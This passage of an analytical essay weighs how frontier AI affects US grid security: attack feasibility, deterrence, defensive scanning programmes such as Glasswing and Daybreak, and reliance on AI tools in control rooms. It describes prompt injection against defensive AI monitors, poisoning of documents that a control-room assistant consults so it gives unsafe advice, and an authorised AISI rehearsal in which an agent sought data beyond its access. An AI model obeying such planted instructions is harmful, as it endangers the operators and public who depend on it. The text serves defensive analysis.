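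All this supports van der Merwe's claim that there is no narrow technical bottleneck. The attacker needs people who can get into networks unnoticed, engineers who understand relays and generators, a way to predict how the grid will respond, and a plan for obstructing repairs. An AI model that became superb at finding software flaws would help with the break-in, but the attacker would still have to do much of the rest.

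### Dozens of targets at once

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a companion GovAI report by Halstead and Righetti (2026), sorts attackers by the size of operation they can run, using a scale RAND published in 2024. A well-known criminal group can manage the equivalent of ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. States such as North Korea and Iran can manage the equivalent of about 100 people working for a year with $10 million. The top tier covers operations comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. A small survey put the number of states capable of such operations at about five, including the United States, China and Russia. Van der Merwe says only that top-tier states "may already possess" what a $100 billion attack would take, which puts such an attack somewhere near the top of this scale.

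The difficulty of a catastrophic grid attack seems to depend less on the number of targets than on how many separately run organisations the attackers have to penetrate, and whether they can keep each one from recovering. In 2015 attackers in Ukraine opened breakers at more than 50 substations, but those substations belonged to three companies, the groundwork had begun as early as May 2014, and the power was back the same day.

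Lee and colleagues tried to quantify this by simulating the Lloyd's attack. They took the 244 power plants in the region with at least one large generator, excluding nuclear, wind and solar. They gave the attackers a fixed chance of taking over each plant, starting with the biggest, and counted the attack as a success if it damaged 18,000 MW of generation. They ran the simulation 500,000 times at each setting. The table gives the attackers' success rate.

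| Chance of taking over each plant | At most 50 generators damaged | No limit on generators | No limit, 20 largest plants fully secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.06% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 7% | 17% | 1% |
| 20% | 60% | 99% | 86% |
| 40% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

Lee and colleagues think that the 10 per cent row best matches the attackers in Lloyd's scenario, so they agree that the scenario is possible but improbable. More importantly, they find that attackers who were just twice as good at taking over a plant would probably succeed.

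To take over a plant, an attacker must get into the control room, find generators that the attack can damage, and overcome their protection. If the chances of these are 50, 50 and 40 per cent, multiplying them gives an overall chance of 10 per cent. An AI agent that raised only the first to 90 per cent would raise the overall chance to 18 per cent, without knowing anything new about generators. In this model, a capability that looks narrow can matter a great deal, even though no single capability is sufficient.

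The simulation favours attackers in other ways. It ignores the risk that someone discovers the campaign partway through, treats every large generator in a captured plant as vulnerable, and assumes, as Lloyd's did, that losing 18,000 MW would bring down the region's grid. It favours defenders by treating the plants as independent, because a flaw in equipment that many plants share could expose all of them. Lee and colleagues also found that the figures in the Lloyd's scenario are inconsistent, so the 10 per cent is partly guesswork. The finding that there is a sharp threshold is probably more reliable than the estimate of where it lies.

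### Why capable states have held back

If a handful of states may already be able to carry out such an attack, its difficulty cannot fully explain why none has tried. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thought in 2017 that security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable adversary. If that is right, deterrence is a large part of the reason. A week-long blackout would kill people as hospital generators failed and homes overheated, and the US government would be under great pressure to strike back at whoever was responsible.

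The difficulty of the attack also helps deterrence, because when only about five states could have carried it out, investigators have a short list of suspects. In the Lloyd's scenario, nobody ever identifies the attackers, but a foreign government could hardly count on remaining unidentified.

Fear of retaliation may make attackers choose a smaller attack instead of giving up. One of the risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a state that wants the option of disabling part of the US grid during a future crisis. The state aims to cause billions of dollars in losses while staying below the level that would make retaliation certain, and about a million customers lose power. This is the behaviour one would expect if deterrence works against the largest attacks but is weaker against smaller ones.

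AI companies set some safeguards in advance, to take effect once a model can do a specified kind of harm. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at damage above $100 billion. Van der Merwe concludes that a $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards of its own. A model that let low-skilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably already be more dangerous in other fields. If a model instead made the attack easier for a top-tier state, the effect is unclear, because such a state may already be able to carry it out but not want to. This argument does not mean that utilities are safe.

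### Objections and replies

AI agents may supply the coordination that attackers have lacked. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers a technically skilled attacker limited mainly by human labour. Agents loosen that limit, and each attempt costs so little that attacks are profitable even if most of them fail. The July attack on Hugging Face is a real example. The company said that an autonomous agent system had driven it "end to end", according to *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026).

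The obvious reply is that grid attackers can tolerate fewer failures than criminals can. An extortionist who tries 1,000 companies and gets into ten can still profit. Someone planning a blackout needs many intrusions to succeed and stay hidden until the same moment, and every clumsy attempt may alert the rest of the industry. In the Lloyd's scenario, some power companies notice odd traffic, take it for a fault and wipe the machines, and the attack survives partly because they tell nobody.

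This reply works well against brute force but less well against patient agents. AI systems have become much better at managing many long tasks in parallel, and two OpenAI models succeeded against AISI's hardened network after van der Merwe's report. Those tests used an office-style network without human defenders, so they did not cover the engineering or the concealment. Still, the premise about coordination is likely to become outdated first. Van der Merwe's fallback, that a model this capable would be more dangerous elsewhere, is reasonable advice for an AI company deciding what to test, but it does not protect a utility.

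Deterrence is also the premise most likely to fail suddenly. Van der Merwe applies it only to times without active conflict, and the United States has been in an active conflict. The forecasting group Sentinel reported that in late July 2026, during the war with Iran, a coordinated cyberattack hit water systems in at least seven states, including at least 30 facilities in Minnesota within two days. Investigators were examining whether Iran was responsible. The targets were small, but the attackers evidently considered the risk acceptable.

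The war in Ukraine is somewhat reassuring, because Russia had nothing left to deter it there and still did its strategic damage with missiles. Johansmeyer similarly argues that governments that want to do serious harm tend to prefer conventional weapons, because the damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. That reasoning is weaker for the American mainland, which few adversaries can strike with anything but long-range missiles. For the rest, a cyberattack might be the only option short of a much wider war.

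People with little to lose, such as terrorists or a government about to fall, have mostly lacked the capacity for such an attack, while the states with the capacity have had a great deal to lose. The grid's current safety depends on that separation, and AI could end it by giving the capacity to people with little to lose. That would also lengthen the list of suspects after an attack, which might tempt a state that hoped to blame somebody else. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but that record is equally consistent with attackers being unable to cause one and with their being afraid to try.

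Van der Merwe concedes that even a much smaller attack would be a disaster. The report calls $10 billion attacks "qualitatively easier" and suggests that they would make more useful warning lines for AI companies. At $143 per person-day, $10 billion means 70 million person-days without power, or ten million people without power for a week. The 2003 blackout was about that size, and it was an accident. Lee and colleagues also note that starting a cascade is easier than damaging generators. Even so, 70 million person-days is 500 to 3,000 times the Ukrainian outage of 2015, so no attack has come near this level either.

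Published damage estimates for attacks of this size should be treated with caution. According to Batteries International, the security company Centrii modelled an attack on the batteries that support the Texas grid and estimated $12 billion to $65 billion in damage, with up to 30 million people affected. At $143 per person per day, damage on that scale would require all 30 million to lose power for between three days and two weeks. It is not clear that disconnecting batteries would cause an outage that long, and Centrii sells security assessments to energy companies. The lower end of the estimate is more believable than the upper end.

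Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, seems to hold a middle position. He told the Financial Times that the threat was less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise, according to *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja* from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Lee has had longer than most to consider the threat, as he was one of the outside reviewers of the Lloyd's scenario.

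Self-spreading malware avoids the coordination problem because a worm copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone directing it, so one infection can lead to millions more. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Both could have done far more, since WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine it to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could plausibly have cost around $100 billion, the same as van der Merwe's week-long blackout.

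Unlike a grid attack, a worm has one main technical bottleneck. Its makers need an "elite exploit", Halstead and Righetti's term for code that takes control of a widely used type of system remotely, with high privileges, and without the victim clicking on anything. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked several that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both worms appeared within two months. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands of machines or more, and many people would presumably do so again if they could.

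Halstead and Righetti surveyed a small group of security experts and skilled forecasters, 17 to 21 in each round, between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit within three months. In the resulting risk model, this capability added roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm attack. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Mythos model proved much better at developing exploits than its predecessors.

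A worm that wipes office computers does not open circuit breakers, and Halstead and Righetti exclude physical damage from their estimates. The worm is therefore a poor objection to the claim that a catastrophic grid attack is very hard, though it is a good reason not to extend that claim to catastrophic cyberattacks in general. It could also disrupt the energy supply indirectly, since a fuel or power company that no longer trusts its network may shut down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did.

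### What would change a sceptic's mind

Cyberattacks on the Ukrainian grid interrupted supply only briefly, so if malware cut power for days, even in one town, that would be important evidence against this view. The evidence would be even stronger if the attacker had destroyed a transformer or large generator through its controls, or had kept experienced operators from restoring supply by hand.

Tests could provide a warning before that happens. Useful tests would give AI agents several industrial networks at once, each with different equipment and a security team on duty, and measure how many the agents could take over and hold without anyone noticing. If the simulation by Lee and colleagues is even roughly right, a rise from one in ten networks to one in five should worry a sceptic more than a near-perfect score against a single network. A sceptic should also worry if someone discovers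 a serious flaw in protection equipment that hundreds of utilities share, because an attack that worked on one utility could then work on many others.

A sceptic would have to reconsider the argument from deterrence if a state caused a sizeable blackout in peacetime and suffered little for it. The sceptical view would be stronger if open-weight models catch up in 2027 with the ones AISI tested, as Haigh expects, and grid attacks two years later still last only hours and affect only one or two utilities. It would then be much harder to argue that only a lack of skilled labour had been protecting the grid.

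## The view that AI can give defenders the advantage

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, so AI could also make a grid harder to attack. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI can transform American cyber defence if governments, companies and local operators adopt it quickly and widely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's programme for finding flaws in important software, anticipates a world in which "hacking is far less prevalent". Both predict a dangerous period before these gains.

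### Why defenders could come out ahead

A software company has its own source code and the people who wrote it, whereas an attacker often has only the finished product. The company can scan each new version before release and remove flaws before attackers can exploit them. If it finds a flaw later, it has to write the fix only once, although every customer still has to install it. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the Mythos model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model.

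The security saying that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once fairly describes the outer edge of a network. Once inside a utility's network, an intruder has to move from machine to machine towards the control systems without setting off an alarm that someone acts on, and then cause an effect that operators can't quickly reverse. If this took ten steps, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the intruder, the intruder would stay hidden throughout about 35 per cent of the time. If AI monitoring raised the risk at each step to 30 per cent, that would fall to about 3 per cent. Real steps are not independent, because someone who has evaded a monitor once can probably do it again, but modest improvements in detection can still add up over many steps.

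The offence-defence balance is the cost of causing a given amount of harm relative to the cost of preventing it. AI lowers both. Suppose the cost of breaking into a utility falls from $100,000 to $10,000, while the cost of keeping intruders out falls from $1 million to $50,000. The balance moves towards defence even though attacks become much cheaper, because defenders go from spending ten times as much as attackers to five times as much.

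Some defenders can be worse off than that average. At $10,000, many more people can afford to attack, and they can profit from smaller victims. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that small water and energy operators may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort, and that automation would probably change this. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He considers getting the same capabilities to defenders before attackers one of the most effective responses.

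### Why it may get worse first

Old software contains many undiscovered flaws, which do no harm until someone finds them. Suppose a program has 600 serious flaws. Before AI, its owner and its attackers each found about five a month, so most remained unknown to both. If both sides now have a model that finds 100 a month, attackers could know about nearly every unfixed flaw within six months. The owner's security then depends on how many flaws it can fix and how many new ones its programmers add.

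| Flaws fixed per month | New flaws per month | Open after 6 months | Open after 12 months | Open after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 450 | 300 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 30 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

An owner that fixes 30 flaws a month eventually has a safer program than ever before, but only after more than a year in which attackers can choose from hundreds of flaws. Fixing 100 a month shortens that period to about six months, even if the owner finds flaws no faster. Who has the advantage in the long run therefore depends on whether programmers add flaws more slowly than they remove them, while the length of the transition depends mostly on how fast the owner fixes flaws.

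AI also affects the number of new flaws. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10 per cent of its coding work. If companies use AI to write much more code without scanning it properly, they could end up in the bottom row of the table. A utility also has to install each fix after the software's owner writes it, which can add months to the transition.

### What AI does for a defender

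*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes several methods that AISI tried on a test copy of its own research platform. The simplest was to give a model the source code and ask for a security review. This produced the most warnings labelled "high" or "critical", but many exaggerated the danger or concerned problems that AISI had already dealt with elsewhere. Senior engineers spent so much time checking the warnings that this method, although the easiest to start, took the most work overall.

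AISI also rehearsed an attack. It gave an AI agent an ordinary researcher's access and told it to reach information the researcher should not see. Separately, a security specialist directed a model by hand and approved each action. Both approaches found the same hidden weakness, which took five steps to exploit and let one user reach other people's data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for less than £150 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and the whole two-week exercise cost less than £1,000 in tokens.

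A rehearsal also tests alerting systems. AISI's basic commercial system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. An organisation with only the basic system would have learned that it could miss this kind of activity, even if the agent had found no new flaw.

After a model reports a flaw, someone has to reproduce it and judge whether an attacker could use it. Models can help by challenging each other's findings, and can also draft and test a repair before an engineer reviews it. According to the trade journal POWER, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, was sceptical at first but has acknowledged that some AI-written patches are good. Repairs to a utility's control equipment will be harder to test.

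Defenders also need to notice intruders who get in despite the repairs. Amazon Web Services reports that AI has cut the average time its security engineers spend analysing logs from six hours to seven minutes. The security company Palo Alto Networks cites research showing that in 75 per cent of breaches the logs held warning signs, but fragmented tools hid them. Both companies sell security services, but language models are well suited to this problem because much of the work is reading large amounts of dull text. A model can also look for intruders by comparing odd events across many machines, and write rules to detect newly discovered techniques.

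AI monitoring gives attackers a new target. An attacker can hide instructions in material that the defensive model reads, and CSIS warns that this can make the model disclose private information or even turn the defences against their owner. CSIS also finds that the strongest results for AI defence still come from controlled tests and pilot projects, with little evidence yet from large-scale infrastructure.

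### The British government's trial

The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science ministry, described one of the better-documented pilots in *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026. In weekly hackathons held over a month across nine government organisations, participants used frontier models to search the government's public code. Officials had already checked this code before publication, so they could share it with AI companies after little extra review.

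The organisers let each team build its own tools. One team passed code through six AI agents, each of which challenged the previous one's conclusions. One agent lowered the rating of a flaw after finding a backup mechanism. A team member then checked every line by hand. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had models investigate the leads, including whether several minor flaws could combine into a serious one. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into instructions that a model could reuse.

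Participants spent £13,000 on tokens and reported 407 findings, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical. One of these, in code behind a key digital service, could have let an outsider run commands on the system that builds the software. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The centre concluded that how teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used, and that many models close to the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. This is encouraging for defenders who cannot get access to a restricted model, but equally so for attackers in the same position.

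The £32 covers only tokens, not the time of the people who ran the agents and checked the results. The centre also gave no total for critical flaws, and it ran no comparison group without AI, so the trial can't show how many of the 407 an ordinary scanner would have found. The trial does show that public bodies can fix the flaws AI finds when they control the code. A second phase will include the government's private code, which is closer to a utility's situation but still quite different from a substation's.

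### Glasswing and the gap between finding and fixing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is much larger. In April 2026 the company gave its launch partners, mostly big technology firms, and over 40 other organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June, including some in power and water. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

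By 22 May, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software that they or the model rated as high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed in total. It has published much more about a parallel effort to scan open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The table uses figures from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard for 2 November.

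| Stage | Number of findings | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Known to have a patch | 629 | 1.7% |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. About one in eight of the reported flaws has a known patch. Anthropic says human checking limits the pace, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to design repairs.

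The gap between candidates and patches has grown. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the figures from around September, when Anthropic listed 26,153 candidates and 421 patches. By 2 November there were 11,813 more candidates and 208 more patches, or about 57 new candidates for each new patch. In the made-up program above, this would be like buying a much better scanner and hiring almost nobody to do the repairs.

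Those numbers make the problem look worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the software industry's usual 90-day disclosure period means that patches appear well after discoveries. Many of the flaws also don't matter much. Patrick Garrity of the security data company VulnCheck found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Jay Gazlay, a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), went further in October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*: "Most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored." He wants agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers are known to use.

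A better measure of progress would be the number of dangerous flaws that attackers can no longer use on real systems, but nobody publishes it. Anthropic cannot say how many users have installed the 629 available patches. Some of these patches matter to industry. The dashboard lists two advisories for open62541, a free library that implements a communication standard common in industrial equipment. A single fix to the library can protect many products if their makers adopt it.

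Private companies have repaired their code faster. Business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for them. Anthropic thinks they were faster largely because they were fixing their own code. That supports the argument from ownership, but the argument is weak for electricity because a utility that owns its network usually doesn't own the software in its controllers and relays, and depends on the vendor for any fix.

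### Daybreak and Gold Eagle

OpenAI's main programme, Daybreak, gives approved defenders access to its models for security work, including specialised cyber models for those who need them. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, committed $1 billion over six months in subsidised access, training and technical support. The programme gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. Much of the $1 billion is in OpenAI's own products, so the cost to the company may be much lower.

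OpenAI also holds meetings with utilities. The second, that same week, drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia who together serve more than half of the US population. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* pointed out that this counts utilities that came to a meeting, whether or not they have scanned or fixed anything. OpenAI had also not disclosed the size of the first group in its training pilot.

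After the summer's attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, plus technical help. It reports that teams reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed the fixes while the water kept flowing. Utilities would want that kind of result, but OpenAI gave no numbers, so it's hard to tell whether the teams made a handful of repairs or hundreds.

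The US government created Gold Eagle to organise the many reports that such programmes produce. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July as a joint effort of the Treasury, CISA and the defence department, and promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" with existing resources. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), software screens incoming reports and removes duplicates, and reports that meet the standard become cases on the platform CISA already uses to coordinate with software makers. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) says that anyone can submit a report, even anonymously.

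Sorting reports is useful when several AI programmes may be finding the same flaws. But Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected some help in deciding what to patch first. In late October, Gazlay said the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, which suggests most of its work still lay ahead. CISA will have to do that work after the Trump administration cut its funding and staff, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

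### If attackers get the same models

Giving defenders early access helps only until attackers catch up. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to six months, so a downloadable equivalent of April's Mythos Preview would arrive around August to October 2026. By early November, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. The British trial found that many models scan code about equally well, which suggests that the head start may have been shorter than it looked. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

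Supporters can reply that a repaired flaw stays repaired. When attackers run the same model on the same code, they will not find the flaws that defenders have removed, and defenders may have a newer model by then. The argument works well for software companies that scan every release. A utility benefits from the head start only once the vendor's fix reaches its equipment, and attackers may have caught up by then.

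### If small utilities never join

Many small utilities have nobody who could run an AI agent or judge its findings. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) observed that subsidised models do not make up for the shortage of workers who understand how to protect physical systems. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that the industry must be able to fix flaws as quickly as AI finds them. The association uses money from the Department of Energy to run a programme that assesses the security of its members' office and control systems.

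Small utilities can benefit without working directly with an AI company. If a vendor fixes a shared component, all its customers can install the fix. OpenAI's partners have also built its models into more than 35 security products and services that a utility could buy or might already have. OpenAI is also working with an information-sharing centre for state and local governments to train staff at public bodies and water systems. This training could reach organisations that would never apply to an AI company.

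How much it matters that some utilities lag behind on security depends on the kind of attack. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, securing the 20 largest plants made success very unlikely for attackers with a 10 per cent chance of taking over each plant. Programmes that start with big utilities may therefore do a lot to prevent a huge blackout. They do much less for a town whose utility is hit by ransomware, which is far more likely.

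### If the sellers of the defence add to the danger

Anthropic and OpenAI build models that make attacks easier and then offer defenders the same models as protection. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* called Glasswing Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat", meaning that it ties important customers to the company. It also noted that the expansion came as Anthropic was preparing to go public. Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

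Anthropic replies that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It posts a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that anyone can later check the published details against it. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't settle every question. Garrity found that in September the dashboard showed 421 patches, while the detailed ledger showed only 202.

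A patch works regardless of why somebody paid for it, so the profit motive is a better reason to distrust the headline numbers than to reject the patches. A company that sells scanning has a reason to advertise how many flaws it finds, and much less reason to mention how few have been fixed. The British trial is useful partly because a public body ran it and reported that the choice of model mattered less than the method, a finding that a company selling the most expensive model would be unlikely to welcome.

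The objection that defenders would depend on these companies is harder to answer. Cyber Security News reported that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic suddenly suspended access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all Glasswing partners, and was working with the US government to restore it. A utility that had replaced its analysts with those models would have lost much of its defence that day without being attacked.

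## The view that reliance on AI and data centres is itself a risk to the grid

AI could make the electricity supply less secure in two independent ways, even if no attacker ever used it. First, grid operators may come to depend on AI tools that give bad advice or suddenly become unavailable, as Anthropic's newest models did for its defence partners in June 2026. Second, data centres use so much electricity that they can leave a region short of power, and a group of them can disturb the grid by switching to their own supply at the same moment.

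### What grid operators use AI for

Much of the AI on today's grids is older and narrower than a frontier model. Forecasting programs learn how demand changes with the weather, holidays and business activity, then predict it from minutes to days ahead. Other programs look for small changes in equipment readings that may signal a fault, or predict storm damage so utilities can trim trees and position repair crews beforehand. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites IEA surveys in which 70 per cent of grid operators reported using AI to manage and plan equipment, 54 per cent to develop the grid, and 23 per cent in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators would take advice from software but were sceptical about relying on it for critical decisions.

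Software that acts on the grid in real time is further off. CSIS reports that the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, identified 12 valuable uses of AI on the grid, and that American utilities have not adopted even the most mature of them at scale.

The potential benefits are large. Congested power lines cost the United States more than $20 billion a year, because operators run expensive power stations near customers when the lines from cheaper ones are full. New power projects typically wait about five years for a connection, partly because of slow engineering studies that AI could speed up. The Department of Energy projects that virtual power plants, which use software to coordinate thousands of home batteries, car chargers and thermostats, could meet 10 to 20 per cent of peak demand by 2030. CSIS also cites a review that found dozens of documented improvements on existing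 practice. The headline figures, however, are estimates of what AI could do, not measurements from a working grid.

Some of AI's benefits to the grid come from using up safety margins. Wind cools a power line and lets it carry more, but operators traditionally set a line's limit by assuming unfavourable weather. AI can estimate the limit for the actual weather. In the earlier example of a city with three lines, the N-1 rule allowed imports of 750 MW. If software raised every line's limit by 20 per cent on a windy day, the city could import 900 MW of cheap power. But if the wind estimate was wrong and line A failed, lines B and C would each carry 20 per cent more than their safe limit, and the city would face the cascade that the rule is meant to prevent.

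### How reliance can go wrong

An AI model's estimate can be wrong without an attack, for example because a sensor has failed or conditions differ from those in the model's training data. Attackers can also falsify readings. Zografopoulos and colleagues compare the small changes that make an image classifier misidentify a picture with similar changes that defeat software for detecting false grid data. An operator might not notice anything odd in the altered readings.

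Operators may also stop checking a tool that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. If a tool gives good advice 99 per cent of the time and operators catch nine out of ten of its mistakes, one recommendation in 1,000 leads to a bad action. If the tool improves to 99.5 per cent but operators relax and catch only half of its mistakes, the rate rises to 2.5 in 1,000. A more accurate tool can therefore make the control room less safe, especially if its reasoning is hard to inspect.

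When many utilities share a model or supplier, they can all go wrong together. Suppose ten neighbouring utilities forecast demand independently, each with a typical error of 300 MW. Some forecasts will be too high and others too low, so the total is typically wrong by only about 950 MW. If all ten rent the same model and it misjudges a cold front in the same way for each of them, the errors add up to 3,000 MW. Utilities normally help each other through shortages, but here none would have planned spare power to lend.

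### A control-room assistant with corrupted documents

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives an example that combines these problems. In the example, a transmission company uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise its operators. The assistant looks up information in engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendors' advisories. An attacker corrupts one of these sources or an update to the model.

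In one scenario, an AI assistant recommends an unsafe action during an emergency, and the action seems consistent with the company's procedures. The operator, who has little time and too many alarms, follows the advice. This changes protection settings, or assumptions about which power stations should run, and puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, so staff take longer to find the cause and recover.

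Security specialists would normally label parts of this as data poisoning, a supply-chain compromise or operator deception. Thapa and colleagues argue that these labels do not explain how a corrupted document becomes a problem for a whole grid, and they propose five dimensions of risk instead.

| Dimension | Question | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders newly do with AI? | Faster detection, tests against simulated attackers |
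| Infiltration pathways | How can corrupted data, models or software get in? | Checks on where data and updates come from |
| Cross-system propagation | How does a failure spread to other systems? | Maps of dependencies, limits on automated action |
| Control authority | Do humans, AI or attackers decide what happens? | Restricted permissions, monitoring, safe fallbacks |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect the failure, contain it and recover? | Trained staff, plans for AI incidents |

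Several of the dimensions can apply at once, and they are not stages. Most don't require the attacker to use AI. Someone could corrupt a manual by hand, and an out-of-date manual could lead to the same bad advice without an attacker.

The example is invented, and Thapa and colleagues built their framework from a literature review, so it describes how such a failure could happen but doesn't estimate how often it would. Existing safeguards would stop many such failures. If bad advice leads an operator to open one wrong breaker, the N-1 rule should cover the loss. Bad advice about protection settings is more worrying, because a wrong setting may go unnoticed until a fault occurs, by which time engineers may have copied it to many substations.

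Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which means giving the AI few permissions and connections, requiring human approval for important steps and keeping a way to undo them. This would limit how far the consequences of bad advice spread, although an operator could still believe it. It works only for tools that managers know about. Staff may use public chatbots without permission to troubleshoot or write code, which Thapa and colleagues call "shadow AI". The IEA's 23 per cent may therefore understate how much AI already influences daily operations.

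### How much power data centres will need

CSIS forecasts that demand from US data centres will grow from 4 gigawatts (GW) to 84 GW by 2030. One gigawatt (1,000 MW) is enough for about 750,000 homes. The 4 GW figure looks too low for all US data centres, because those that disconnected from the grid after a single fault in Virginia in July 2026 were drawing more than 3 GW. It may cover only some types. CSIS considers it a reasonable estimate that data centres will use about 10 per cent of US electricity within this decade.

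NERC forecasts peak demand because a grid must be able to supply its busiest hour. In its long-term assessment, released in January 2026, NERC projects that the summer peak will grow by 224 GW and the winter peak by 245 GW over ten years, according to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. A year earlier, it had projected 132 GW and 149 GW. AI data centres and the digital economy account for most of the growth, with factories, electric vehicles, cryptocurrency mining and heat pumps also contributing. AI's own share is smaller than that of data centres as a whole, because the "digital economy" includes a lot of ordinary computing.

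These forecasts could be wrong in either direction. NERC counts only data centres whose developers have made commitments, so its numbers are probably lower than the technology industry's. Some utilities may be overestimating demand. According to WSOC-TV's *Report questions Duke Energy’s forecast for North Carolina’s energy demand* (2026), large users such as data centres account for about 85 per cent of projected growth in the state, but a state task force found that Duke Energy, the main utility, was forecasting significantly more demand than would come from projects already taking steps to connect. Customers may pay for power stations they don't need if a utility overestimates demand, or face shortages if it underestimates demand.

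### How much of the shortage is due to AI

In the short term, weather and fuel matter more than AI. In its latest assessment, published on 18 November 2026, NERC found that the supply outlook for the coming winter had improved. NERC also expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 areas, partly because of data centres (Skinner, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). The areas at risk are in the Midwest, the Southeast and New England, where extreme weather could cause shortages if gas pipelines or power lines reach their limits (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). NERC had found no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, but analysts considered this a reprieve because they expected the pressure from data centres to return by 2030 (Larson, 2026, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*).

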